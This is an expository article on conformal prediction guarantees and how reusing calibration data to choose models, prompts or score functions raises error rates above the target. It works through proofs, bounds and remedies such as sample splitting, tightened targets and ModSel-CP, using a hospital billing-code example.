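# Reuse of calibration data and selection effects in conformal risk guarantees

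## What a conformal guarantee promises and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that limit how often a predictive system is wrong. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop it in the late 1990s. It works with any model, accurate or not, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. Its error bound holds for small samples as well as large ones. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate, sets aside some labelled cases that were not used in training, and uses them to compute a cut-off on the system's outputs. On average, the error rate on new cases then stays at or below the chosen rate.

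The bound assumes that the developer chose the model, the prompt and the scoring rule before consulting the set-aside cases. A developer who is short of labelled data may well prefer to try several models or prompts on those cases, keep the best one, and calibrate it on the same cases. Whether the bound still holds then depends on which step of its proof uses the assumption.

### Scores and thresholds

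Suppose a language model reads a doctor's note and returns a shortlist of billing codes, from which a clerk picks one. A shortlist that omits the correct code is an error. The hospital will accept errors on at most 10% of visits, so the target rate, α (alpha), is 10%.

To meet the target, the hospital needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases kept out of training and used to set a threshold or certify an error rate. Here it consists of n past visits whose correct codes are known. The hospital also needs a score function, which gives each pair of note and code a number that is higher when the code fits the note worse. One suitable score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the code. The shortlist for a new note contains every code that scores at or below a threshold, which is determined from the calibration set. A higher threshold means longer shortlists and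 fewer errors. Statisticians call such a shortlist a prediction set, and its coverage is one minus its error rate.

The guarantee does not require a good score function. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even scores that are random noise give valid sets, because each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the truth at the promised rate. A poor model gives the hospital long shortlists but does not change the error rate. The target also applies to all visits taken together, not to each group of patients. In another of their examples, the sets always cover the truth for 90% of the population and never for the remaining 10%, which satisfies a 10% target exactly.

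### The proof by ranks

Suppose the hospital has nine calibration visits. It computes the score of the correct code in each and uses the largest of the nine scores as its threshold. The shortlist for a tenth visit misses the correct code only if that code's score is above the threshold, which would make it the largest of the ten scores. If all orderings of the ten visits are equally probable, each score has the same chance of being the largest. Ignoring ties, the error probability is therefore exactly 1/10.

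A conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed archive, although those are not independent. Calibration visits from before a change in the coding rules and new visits from after it would not be exchangeable.

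For other values of n and α, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, prove the bound in several ways. The shortest has three steps.

1. The new score is at or below the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores exactly when it is at or below the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores. Adding a score to a list cannot raise the k-th smallest value, and a new score that lies above that value leaves it where it was.
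2. **The n + 1 scores are exchangeable, because the cases are exchangeable and one fixed score function turns each case into its score.** This is the step that needs the score function to be independent of the calibration data.
3. Exchangeable scores without ties give the new score every rank from 1 to n + 1 with equal probability. The chance of a rank of k or lower is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage.

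Rounding up adds little excess coverage, since without ties the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Omitting the "+ 1" from the formula can bring coverage below the target. With ten calibration visits and α = 10%, a user who omits it would let one of the ten scores exceed the threshold. The threshold is then the ninth smallest score, and the coverage is 9/11, or 82%. The full formula gives k = 10 and a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. With only eight visits it gives k = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method lists every code.

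Although the second step requires a fixed score function, a developer may build that function from a separate training set in any way, with as much trial and error as they like, because the proof then treats the result as given. The textbook's formal requirement is that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable given the training data. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) holds the trained model fixed and makes the same assumption.

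The step rules out a score function that depends on the calibration cases but not, in the same way, on the new one. Swapping the tenth visit with the third would then change the score function, and the ten scores would no longer be exchangeable. An extreme example is a lookup table that gives 0 to the nine stored visits and 1 to everything else. The threshold is then 0, and the system misses the correct code on every new visit.

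Using the calibration set to choose among finished models is a milder form of the same fault. In an exercise in the textbook, a user keeps whichever of two pretrained models has the lower squared error on the calibration set, then calibrates it on the same set. Coverage of 1 − α is then no longer guaranteed. Calibrating either model alone would give a valid threshold, but the selected model was chosen partly because it happened to fit the calibration cases well, so its scores on them tend to be lower than its scores on new cases. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2026) describes the same selection bias when a user keeps the model with the smallest prediction sets. The loss of coverage may be slight when there are few candidates and the calibration set is large.

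### Graded losses and ordered settings

Many constraints fail by degrees. A visit may have six correct codes and a shortlist that omits two of them. Give such a case a loss, here the share of correct codes missing, and call the expected loss on a new case the risk. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal bound from errors to losses of this kind. Write λ for a setting that makes the system more conservative as it grows (in the example, the threshold), R(λ) for the average loss on the calibration set at that setting, and B for the largest possible loss. The rule is to deploy the smallest λ, and so the least conservative setting, that satisfies

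(n/(n + 1)) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term allows for the new case having the worst possible loss. With 99 calibration visits, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 9. With nine visits, the same B and α, and a loss of 0 or 1, they must total 0, so the threshold has to cover all nine correct codes and the rule returns the largest of the nine scores.

In one of the paper's tests, the system marked polyps in medical images, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the risk averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The risk also has a proven lower bound of α − 2B/(n + 1) when cases are independent and losses are non-negative and free of shared jumps.

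The rule uses the calibration data to choose λ, which the rank proof seems to forbid. The proof of its guarantee therefore compares the deployed setting with a hypothetical setting λ*, the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. No one can compute λ* in practice, because the new case has no label yet. But λ* treats all n + 1 cases alike, so by exchangeability the expected loss of the new case at λ* is at most α. The reserve ensures that the deployed setting is never less conservative than λ*. If a more conservative setting never increases the loss on any case, the new case's loss at the deployed setting is no greater than at λ*, so its expected loss there is also at most α. The proof also requires that the most conservative setting meet the target on every case and that the loss be right-continuous in λ.

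An unordered list of models or prompts does not allow such a comparison. Suppose the hospital has twenty prompts and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on the calibration visits. If the new visit had been included, a different prompt might have been chosen, and nothing guarantees that the deployed prompt does at least as well as that one on the new visit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) separates the argument into two steps. Monotone loss makes the choice stable, meaning that leaving one case out does not raise the average loss on the left-out cases, and stability controls the risk. The loss may not be monotone across prompts, and then stability has to come from another source.

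The 2022 paper constructs worst-case non-monotone losses for which the rule's expected loss is arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. The rule behaves much better when it chooses from a finite list of settings and has ample data. For a grid of settings between 0 and 1 whose last member is always safe, Angelopoulos bounds the excess risk by a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n when the cases are independent. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also obtains useful guarantees on a grid, provided the calibration set is large relative to the number of settings.

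One can also restore the guarantee directly by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more conservative one. This makes the result only slightly more conservative if the loss was already nearly monotone. For prompts in an arbitrary order, each prompt's loss would include the failures of all the prompts after it, and the last prompt would still have to meet the target on every case. Learn-then-test can instead certify a fixed list using hypothesis tests.

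### The average guarantee and the high-probability guarantee

The probability in the rank proof is taken over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case. A hospital draws its calibration set only once, and its system then has a fixed but unknown error rate, which may exceed 10%. Under the average guarantee, called "marginal" in the literature, the error rate is at most α on average over possible calibration sets. Under the stricter high-probability guarantee, the deployed system's own error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

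Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out exactly how the error rate varies from one calibration set to another. Assume independent cases and scores without ties. Replace each score by its position in the true distribution of scores, so that a score at the 70th percentile becomes 0.70. The positions of the calibration scores are then independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the deployed system is simply the position of its threshold. The k-th smallest of n uniform draws follows a known law, the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For a target rate of 10% it gives these figures:

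| Calibration cases (n) | Rank k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of an error rate above 10% | Chance of an error rate above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 39% | 23% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 45% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.900 | 0.009 | 48% | under 0.01% |

More calibration data reduces how far the error rate tends to exceed the target when it does, but doesn't make it more likely that the error rate is under the target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. By their calculation, keeping coverage within one percentage point of that target with 90% probability takes 2,491 cases, and keeping it within a tenth of a point takes 244,390.

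Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, checked this on images of colon tissue with a 90% coverage target. Averaged over many calibration sets, coverage was above 90% even with ten images per set, as the average guarantee requires. But 19% of the ten-image sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% (0.85 to the tenth power) that the Beta law predicts. With 200 images per set, the shortfall disappeared. They object that the average guarantee describes a clinic that recalibrates on fresh data before each round of use, whereas real clinics calibrate once or rarely. The objection is fair, but it concerns how users interpret the guarantee and doesn't affect the theorem.

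A user can get the high-probability version of the guarantee by setting the threshold at a higher rank k among the n calibration scores. The deployed error rate exceeds a level E only if at most n − k calibration scores fall in the worst fraction E of the score distribution, and the probability of this follows from the binomial distribution. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) restates the theorem in this form, for any fixed training set. With 100 calibration visits, moving the threshold from the 91st smallest score to the 95th cuts the chance of an error rate above 10% from 45% to 6%, but makes the shortlists longer. With fewer than 22 visits, even the largest score is too low a threshold to bring that chance down to 10%.

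Vovk also gives a simpler but looser bound, α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 100 visits and δ = 0.1, this bound puts the plain rule's error rate below 20.7%, while the exact binomial calculation puts it below about 14%.

The high-probability guarantee requires independent cases, because the sample quantiles of scores that are only exchangeable may not converge to the true quantiles. Like the rank proof, it also requires a fixed score function, because scores used to choose the function are no longer uniform draws from its score distribution.

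This spread makes selection effects hard to detect from a single system. An error rate of 12% with 100 calibration cases may result from a correct procedure and an ordinary draw. The harm from selection appears in the mean error rate over many independent calibration sets or random splits.

### Training, choosing and calibrating

Such a system can use labelled data to train a model, choose among candidates (models, prompts, score functions or settings), and calibrate the threshold. The proof treats combinations of these uses as follows.

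| Use of the data | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|
| Separate sets for training, choosing and calibrating | Yes |
| One set for training and choosing, another for calibrating | Yes. Overfitting may lengthen the shortlists but does not raise the error rate above the target on average |
| One set for training, another for both choosing and calibrating | Not in general. It holds if the choice is a setting from a fixed, ordered family with monotone loss |
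| One set for both training and calibrating | Not with a single trained model. It holds for full conformal prediction |

Sample splitting divides the held-out data between choosing and calibrating. It is always available, but it leaves a smaller n for each task. If the hospital uses half of its 100 calibration visits to choose a prompt, the standard deviation of its realised coverage rises from 0.030 to 0.041.

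Full conformal prediction, in the last row, is the older and more general method. The version described so far, split conformal prediction, is a special case of it. Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by treating the new case like the others. For each possible code, the user adds the new note to the data with that code as its provisional label, trains the model on all n + 1 cases, and keeps the code if the new note's score is not too high among the n + 1. When the provisional label is correct, every case has played the same part in training, so the scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. The training procedure must ignore the order of the cases, and the user must in principle retrain once for every possible label. Liang and colleagues use the same approach to choose among pretrained models without splitting the data.

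Full conformal prediction automatically keeps only the average guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that, whenever the inputs are continuously distributed, there is a score function that ignores the order of the cases and makes the method fail on practically every new case for a fraction of data sets close to α. The score function in the proof is artificial, and ordinary ones may behave well. Still, a user who needs assurance about the one system they deploy can get it without further assumptions by using a fixed score function and a fresh calibration set of independent cases.

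## How far selection can raise the error rate

When a developer compares several candidate score functions on the calibration set, one may need only a low threshold because it ranks correct codes well or because the calibration visits happened to be easy for it. Choosing the candidate with the lowest threshold favors both good ranking and luck. Only the good ranking carries over to new visits, so the threshold is too low for them and the shortlists omit the correct code more often than the target allows.

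This can happen even if none of the candidates is faulty. How much coverage is lost depends on the number of candidates, K, the number of calibration cases, the target rate, and how often the candidates fail on the same cases.

### Equally good scores and nine calibration visits

Suppose the hospital has K equally good score functions but does not know they are equally good. The distribution of values on correct codes is the same for every function, as is the distribution on incorrect codes, and the values of different functions are independent. The hospital calibrates every function on the same nine visits with a 10% target and keeps the one with the lowest threshold, because it expects that function to give the shortest shortlists.

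For one function, the coverage follows the Beta distribution from the previous section, here Beta(9, 1). This is the distribution of the largest of nine uniform draws between 0 and 1, so the coverage falls below t with probability t⁹.

Because the functions share one distribution, the lowest threshold also has the lowest coverage. The lowest of K independent coverages is above t only if all K are, which has probability (1 − t⁹)^K. The mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under this curve, so the expected coverage after selection is

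E(K) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t⁹)^K dt.

Integrating by parts gives E(K) = 9K · [E(K − 1) − E(K)], which rearranges to E(K) = E(K − 1) · 9K/(9K + 1). Since E(0) = 1,

E(K) = 9/10 × 18/19 × 27/28 × … × 9K/(9K + 1).

With two candidates, the expected coverage is 85.3%, so the error rate rises from 10% to 14.7%. The error rate reaches 21.7% with five candidates and 27.1% with ten. The second candidate adds 4.7 percentage points but the tenth adds only 0.8, because a new candidate changes the result only when it happens to beat all the earlier ones.

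### Redrawing the calibration set

The same loss occurs if the developer calibrates a single score function K times, on K fresh sets of nine visits, and keeps the lowest threshold. The K coverages are again independent draws from Beta(9, 1), and the developer again keeps the smallest.

*Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) proves this law for any n and α. The general version replaces t⁹ in the integral with the cumulative distribution function of Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is the rank of the threshold. In one of the paper's tests, the least conservative of 20 calibrations averaged 89.2% coverage, against 90.0% for a single calibration without selection. The formula gives the same drop for about 5,000 calibration cases.

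A regulator auditing a vendor's calibrated system cannot prove selection from the threshold alone, because the lowest of 20 draws is still a value that an honest calibration could have produced. But a threshold selected this way lies, on average, at about the 5th percentile of honest thresholds. A regulator who knew the honest distribution and flagged its lowest 15% would catch 96% of these selected thresholds, while wrongly flagging 15% of honest vendors.

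### Larger calibration sets and rarer errors

The table gives the selected system's average error rate, computed from the Beta law for independent, equally good candidates. The target is 10% in the first three columns of results and 0.1% in the last.

| Candidates (K) | n = 9 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 0.12% |
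| 5 | 21.7% | 13.5% | 11.1% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 14.9% | 11.5% | 0.18% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 16.1% | 11.8% | 0.20% |

For large n the excess over the target is roughly

a(K) · √(α(1 − α)/n),

where the square root is the standard deviation of the coverage and a(K) is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables. The values of a(K) for 2, 5, 10 and 20 candidates are 0.56, 1.16, 1.54 and 1.87. With 20 candidates and 1,000 cases the excess is therefore about 1.8 points. With 100 cases the approximation gives 5.6 points and the exact figure is about 6, because the Beta distribution is skewed towards high error rates.

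The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the calibration set grows, and it rises only slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 calibration cases, even 1,000 independent candidates would raise the error rate only to about 13%. Papamichalis and colleagues note that a(K) approaches √(2 log K) for very long lists (log is the natural logarithm throughout), but at K = 20 that expression gives 2.45, well above the true 1.87.

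In the last column the error rate doubles, although it rises by only 0.1 percentage points. If the system handles a million cases a year, the user expects 1,000 failures and gets 2,000. For a small target, the excess as a share of the target is about a(K)/√(αn), where αn is the expected number of calibration failures at the target rate. This number is 100 in the column for n = 1,000 and only 5 in the last column. The relative increase is therefore about the same for 5,000 cases with a 0.1% target as for 50 cases with a 10% target. With 20 such candidates and a 0.1% target, keeping the relative increase below a fifth takes nearly 100,000 calibration cases.

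### A bound for any finite list

Real candidates differ in quality and are not independent, and a developer may choose among them by accuracy, cost or the length of the shortlists. A general guarantee has to hold for all such choices. The selected system can miss only if at least one of the K calibrated candidates misses, so its error rate is at most Kα. This crude bound assumes only exchangeability, but with 20 candidates and a 10% target it equals 200%, so it rules out no possible error rate.

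Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, replaced the factor K by a logarithm. They considered a procedure that calibrates K models on the same n cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets. If the cases are independent draws from one source, its average coverage is at least

(1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − [√(log(2K)/2) + 1/3]/√n.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, proved a similar result for what they call tuning bias, the extra gap between promised and actual coverage caused by tuning and calibrating on the same data. For K candidates they bound it by

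√(log(2K)/(2n)) + 1/√(2n · log(2K)).

Both results rely on uniform convergence, which means that the error rates measured on the calibration set are close to the true error rates for all candidates at once.

1. Take one candidate. For every threshold t, compare the share of calibration cases that score at or below t with the true share in the population. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that the largest of these differences, over all thresholds, exceeds u with probability at most 2·exp(−2nu²).
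2. The chance that this happens for at least one of K candidates is at most K times as large, or 2K·exp(−2nu²).
3. Outside that event, every candidate has true coverage within u of its calibration coverage at every threshold. This includes the selected candidate at its own threshold, where the calibration coverage is at least (1 + 1/n)(1 − α) by construction. The true coverage is thus at least that value minus u.
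4. To bound the average loss, integrate the probability in step 2 over u. That expression is above 1, and so uninformative, until u reaches √(log(2K)/(2n)). This stretch contributes the main term of the bound, and the remaining tail contributes the small correction.

If we instead set the probability in step 2 to δ, we get a high-probability guarantee, which Yang and Kuchibhotla also state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage of the deployed system is at least (1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − √(log(2K/δ)/(2n)). For 20 candidates, 1,000 cases, a 10% target and δ = 0.1, the error rate is below 15.4% with probability at least 90%.

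The argument holds for any rule the developer uses to choose, including a deliberate search for the worst coverage. It requires independent cases and a list of candidates fixed before anyone consults the calibration data. A developer who reads the calibration failures and then writes a new prompt has added a candidate that was not on the list, so that case needs the analysis of feedback over many rounds. Yang and Kuchibhotla point out that the proof also covers a developer who splits the data several times, trains and calibrates on each split, and keeps the split with the smallest prediction sets.

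For K = 20 and n = 100, Zeng and colleagues' bound allows a loss of 17 points, while the exact loss for independent, equally good candidates is about 6. Most of the difference comes from the first step, which must hold at every possible threshold, including one in the middle of the score distribution, where the calibration share fluctuates most. The variance of that share is 1/(4n) in the middle but only 0.09/n at a threshold that excludes 10% of cases. The bound also covers errors in both directions, although only a threshold that is too low does harm.

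This makes the bound useless in practice when the target error rate is low. With 20 candidates, 5,000 cases and a 0.1% target, the bound allows a loss of 2.4 percentage points, or 24 times the target, while the loss in the worked example is 0.1 points. Even the crude bound Kα is tighter, since it limits the error rate to 2%.

Liang and colleagues conclude from Yang and Kuchibhotla's result that selection cannot reduce coverage much when log(2K) is far below n, and that the guarantee is uninformative when K is very large. One can also lower the target error rate by the amount of the bound before calibrating, but they found that this often gives extremely wide prediction sets.

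### Tuned parameters

Many developers adjust continuous parameters rather than choosing from a list, and then K is infinite. For a score function with d tuned parameters, Zeng and colleagues give the bound

C · √((d + 1)/n),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. It would mean that a developer who tunes ten parameters needs only 5.5 times as much data, for the same bound, as one who tunes a single parameter. The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the family can divide into included and excluded in every possible way. Uniform convergence does hold with a loss of at most C·√(V/n), where V is the VC dimension of all the rules "score at or below t" that the tuning could produce.

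The weak point is the claim that V is at most d + 1. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the assumption that the score is continuous and bounded as the parameters vary, but that assumption is not enough. Suppose the score is sin(λx), with one parameter λ, and the input x is one of the m numbers 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any division of these numbers into two groups, some λ makes the score negative on one group and positive on the other. A developer can therefore use this smooth formula like the lookup table of the previous section, tuning λ until every calibration input has a negative score and every other input has a positive one. The threshold is then negative, and the system fails on every input outside the calibration set. If m is much larger than n, the error rate is close to 100% with a single tuned parameter, whatever the size of n.

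The bound holds for some common kinds of tuning. If the final score is a weighted sum of d given scores and the developer tunes only the weights, the rules are half-spaces in d dimensions, and their VC dimension is at most d + 1. For neural networks, the complexity has to be worked out for the specific family. Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba (2026) do this in *SCOPE Before You Sample* for a method that uses one held-out set both to shape a Bayesian model's predictions and to set the threshold. Their theorem requires a class of score functions that is fixed without reference to the held-out data and is certain to contain the fitted function. Coverage is then at least 1 − α minus twice the Rademacher complexity of the resulting rules, which measures how well the rules can match random plus and minus signs attached to the cases. For the network types they consider, with the architecture held fixed,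 this penalty shrinks like √(log n/n). They note that the bound can be vacuous at the sample sizes in their experiments.

Zeng and colleagues also use their bound to rank methods. Temperature scaling has one parameter, a number that divides all of a classifier's raw outputs. Vector scaling has two parameters per class, a multiplier and an offset. Zeng and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling has the smaller tuning bias because its bound is smaller. This does not follow, because an upper bound only limits how large the bias can be, and the method with the larger bound may still have the smaller bias. For the same reason, a bound that grows with the number of parameters does not prove that the bias grows with it. The evidence on both points comes from their measurements, not from the bound, which they describe as not tight without further assumptions.

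### Evidence that the loss can be real

The worked example above shows that selection can do harm. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves a more general result for a rule that goes through m settings in order and deploys the first whose calibration losses are low enough. Its upper bound on the excess risk is again of order √(log m/n), provided that the last setting meets the target on average. The paper also proves a lower bound: for any fixed target and all sufficiently large n, some distribution of losses makes the excess at least a constant times √(log m/n), as long as log m is no larger than n. No proof could therefore remove the logarithm or the square root for this rule in general, though a different rule might do better.

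An exact case in the same paper shows how the harm sets in. Every setting except the last fails on a share p of cases, independently of the others, and p is above the target. The last setting never fails. If q is the chance that one bad setting looks acceptable on the calibration set, and there are m bad settings, the deployed system's risk is

p · [1 − (1 − q)^m].

With p = 20%, a target of 10% and 100 calibration cases, a bad setting passes if it fails on at most nine cases, which has a probability of 0.23%. With 100 bad settings the risk is 4.2%, because the rule usually rejects them all and ends at the safe one. With 300 it is 10.1%, just over the target, and with 1,000 it is 18.1%. If the hospital had used 1,000 calibration cases, the chance of a given bad setting passing would have been below one in a trillion, and even 1,000 bad settings would have added almost no risk.

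In the earlier example, each candidate had its own calibrated threshold and an average error rate of 10%, and selection raised the chosen candidate's average above that. In this example, the candidates are fixed systems, most of them unacceptable, and a longer list gives more of them a chance to pass by accident. A list of prompts can have either problem, depending on whether the developer recalibrates a threshold for each prompt or only checks each prompt's failure rate.

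### When selection does little harm

The loss shrinks when the candidates tend to fail on the same cases. Twenty versions of a prompt that differ by a few words share most of their luck, so picking the luckiest gains little. If the candidates are equally good and the failures of any two have correlation ρ, the large-sample excess becomes

a(K) · √(1 − ρ) · √(α(1 − α)/n).

With 20 candidates, 1,000 cases and a 10% target, the excess is 1.8 percentage points if the candidates' errors are independent and 0.6 if they have a correlation of 0.9. Independence is close to the worst case. Candidates that never failed on the same case would have a correlation of −0.11 at this target, which would make the excess only about 5% larger than under independence.

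The formula also applies when a developer repeatedly splits one archive at random instead of collecting fresh calibration sets. If each calibration set is half of the archive, any two share half their cases on average, so ρ is about 0.5. Choosing the most favourable split then raises the error rate about 70% as much as choosing among independent draws would.

At a correlation of 1, the loss disappears. Zeng and colleagues prove that tuning causes no bias if every allowed setting leaves the order of the scores unchanged across all cases and labels. The threshold moves with the scores, so each prediction set stays the same, which also means that tuning cannot make the sets smaller. Temperature scaling has this property when there are two classes and the score is one minus the predicted probability. With more classes, it can reorder the scores of different cases, and the proof no longer applies.

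The guarantee also nearly holds when one candidate almost always wins. Suppose the developer selects the same candidate on all but a share ε of possible calibration sets. The deployed system can miss only if that candidate misses or the developer chose another one, so its average error rate is at most α + ε. For example, take two independent candidates whose thresholds vary from one calibration set to the next with standard deviation s. If their true thresholds are 4s apart, the worse one wins on only about 0.2% of calibration sets, and the excess error is about 2% of what it would be with two equally good candidates. Most of the excess error therefore comes from near ties, where luck decides the choice and the choice hardly affects performance. Papamichalis and colleagues use the same inequality in a fix for repeated calibration, which rounds thresholds so that most redraws give the same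 system.

For settings along a scale, a very fine grid need not increase the excess risk more than a coarse one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* assumes that a small change in the setting can change the loss on any case by only a small amount. Many nearly identical settings then count as only a few distinct ones, so the bound on the excess risk shrinks like √(log n/n) regardless of the number of grid points. This assumption is hard to justify for prompts, which have no natural order or distance.

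The excess error also depends on how the developer chooses. Picking the prompt with the best calibration accuracy tends to select for luck in accuracy, which only partly overlaps with the luck that lowers the threshold. For independent, equally good candidates and large n, a criterion that has correlation r with the part of the coverage loss due to chance produces about r times the excess in the table. If the developer chooses by price or speed, measured on other data, r is zero and the guarantee still holds.

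A choice that uses the calibration inputs but not their labels is an intermediate case. The developer cannot see which cases the candidates got wrong, so there is less to exploit, and with a short list of candidates the error rate will usually rise only a little. But the lookup table needs only the stored notes, not their codes, and it still fails on every new visit. The new case's input, unlike its label, is known before the system has to answer, so the developer can choose by a label-free criterion that treats that input and the n calibration inputs alike. All n + 1 scores then remain exchangeable and the average guarantee holds exactly, but the developer must repeat the choice for each new case.

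## Choosing a model or score without losing the guarantee

If a developer uses the same cases to choose a model or score and to set its threshold, the guarantee breaks unless they correct for the reuse, for example with a stricter target or a randomised choice. Alternatively, they can split the data, using one part to choose the model or score and the other to set the threshold.

### Choosing on one part, calibrating on the other

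In sample splitting, the hospital divides its n labelled visits at random into n₁ visits for choosing and n₂ for calibrating. It compares the candidates on the n₁ visits, keeps one, and computes that candidate's threshold from the other n₂ visits with the usual formula.

Yang and Kuchibhotla prove this by holding the training data and the choosing part fixed, which also fixes the chosen score function. The n₂ remaining cases are still exchangeable with the new case, so the rank proof applies. The error rate is therefore at most α for every possible outcome of the choosing part, and so also on average.

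The proof holds for any number of candidates and any way of choosing among them. The developer may read the failures, write new prompts and test those too, as long as nobody looks at the calibrating part until the score function is final. If the cases are independent, the binomial calculation for the high-probability guarantee also applies to the chosen system.

Splitting the data makes both selection and calibration harder. Suppose prompt A is right and prompt B wrong on 10% of visits, and the reverse happens on 5%. A hospital that compares them on 100 visits picks the worse prompt about 10% of the time. With 50 visits, it does so about 18% of the time. A smaller calibration size n₂ also makes the deployed error rate less predictable. Yang and Kuchibhotla also bound how much wider the resulting sets are than those of the narrowest candidate. If the threshold and the width both change smoothly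 with the coverage, the excess width is of order √(log K/m), where m is the size of the smaller part of the split.

Most advice on split ratios concerns the split between training and calibration data. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, found that the best ratio depends on the learning method, so the common 1:1 split is not best in general. They wrote the expected length of a prediction interval as an ideal length plus two penalties, one for the trained model's error and one of order 1/n₂ for calibration, where n₂ is the number of calibration cases. For linear regression, balancing the penalties gives training and calibration sets of similar size. For a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging nearby cases, the training set should grow like n₂^(1 + d/4), where d is the number of input variables. With four inputs and 100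 calibration cases, that means about 10,000 training cases, ignoring constant factors.

Das and colleagues also suggest trying several ratios on small subsamples and using the one that gives the shortest intervals. They draw the subsamples from the full data set, including cases later used for calibration, so the choice of ratio depends on calibration data. The effect is probably small, because the procedure tunes a single number and averages it over several subsamples. A developer can avoid it by estimating the ratio on separate data.

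The reasoning of Das and colleagues suggests how to divide cases between choosing and calibrating, though they do not address the question themselves. Choosing from a few options is usually easier than training a model. If one prompt is much better, a modest number of cases is enough to identify it, and if two are nearly equal, picking the wrong one does little harm. This favours using more of the cases for calibration, especially when the target is low. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 calibration cases to give a finite threshold. In small samples it also helps to make α(n₂ + 1) a whole number. With a 10% target, 19 calibration cases give coverage of exactly 90%, while 18 give 94.7% and longer shortlists.

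### Tightening the target

Instead of splitting, a developer can calibrate every candidate at a stricter target, so that the coverage after selection is still high enough. Under Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound, coverage is at least 1 − α after any choice among K candidates if each threshold covers at least this share of the calibration cases:

1 − α + [√(log(2K)/2) + 1/3]/√n.

With two candidates, the term in square brackets is about 1.17. If n = 100 and the target is 10%, each threshold would have to cover 0.90 + 0.117, or 101.7%, of the calibration cases. No finite threshold can do that, so the method returns every possible answer, which in a regression problem is an infinitely wide interval. Liang and colleagues observed this in their simulations. At the 10% target, a finite threshold requires at least 136 calibration cases with two candidates and 287 with twenty. At a 0.1% target, it requires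 about 1.36 million with two candidates.

This happens because the bound is loose, since the actual loss with two candidates is small. A cruder correction does better here. It relies on the bound Kα, so the developer calibrates each candidate at α/K. With two candidates and 100 cases, this moves each threshold from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. The correction assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, and it allows a different choice for each new input. But it needs more cases as the list grows, and with twenty candidates and a 10% target it needs at least 199.

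A developer who wants a high-probability guarantee can tighten the confidence level instead of the target. For each of the K candidates, the binomial calculation gives a threshold at which the error rate exceeds α with probability at most δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K calibrated candidates then meet the target, and the developer may deploy any one of them. For 100 independent calibration cases, a 10% target and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 96th smallest score with two candidates and the 98th with twenty. The same candidate must be used for all new cases, because a system that switched between candidates from case to case could combine the errors of several and exceed the target.

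### Repeating the choice with the new case included

Liang and colleagues' method, ModSel-CP (conformal prediction with model selection), avoids both the split and the stricter target by applying the idea of full conformal prediction to the choice among already trained models. For each possible answer y to the new case, the user takes four steps.

1. Add the new case to the calibration set with y as its provisional label, which makes n + 1 cases.
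2. For each candidate, find the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of its n + 1 scores. This is the candidate's threshold for this y.
3. Choose the candidate whose threshold gives the smallest prediction sets, on average over the n + 1 inputs.
4. Keep y in the final set if the new case's score under the chosen candidate is at or below that candidate's threshold.

When y is the correct answer, the third step treats all n + 1 cases alike, so swapping the new case with a calibration case cannot change which candidate is chosen, whereas it can under uncorrected selection. Because of this symmetry, each of the n + 1 cases has the same chance of scoring at or below the threshold. The threshold is defined so that at least a share 1 − α of them do, which means the new case passes with probability at least 1 − α.

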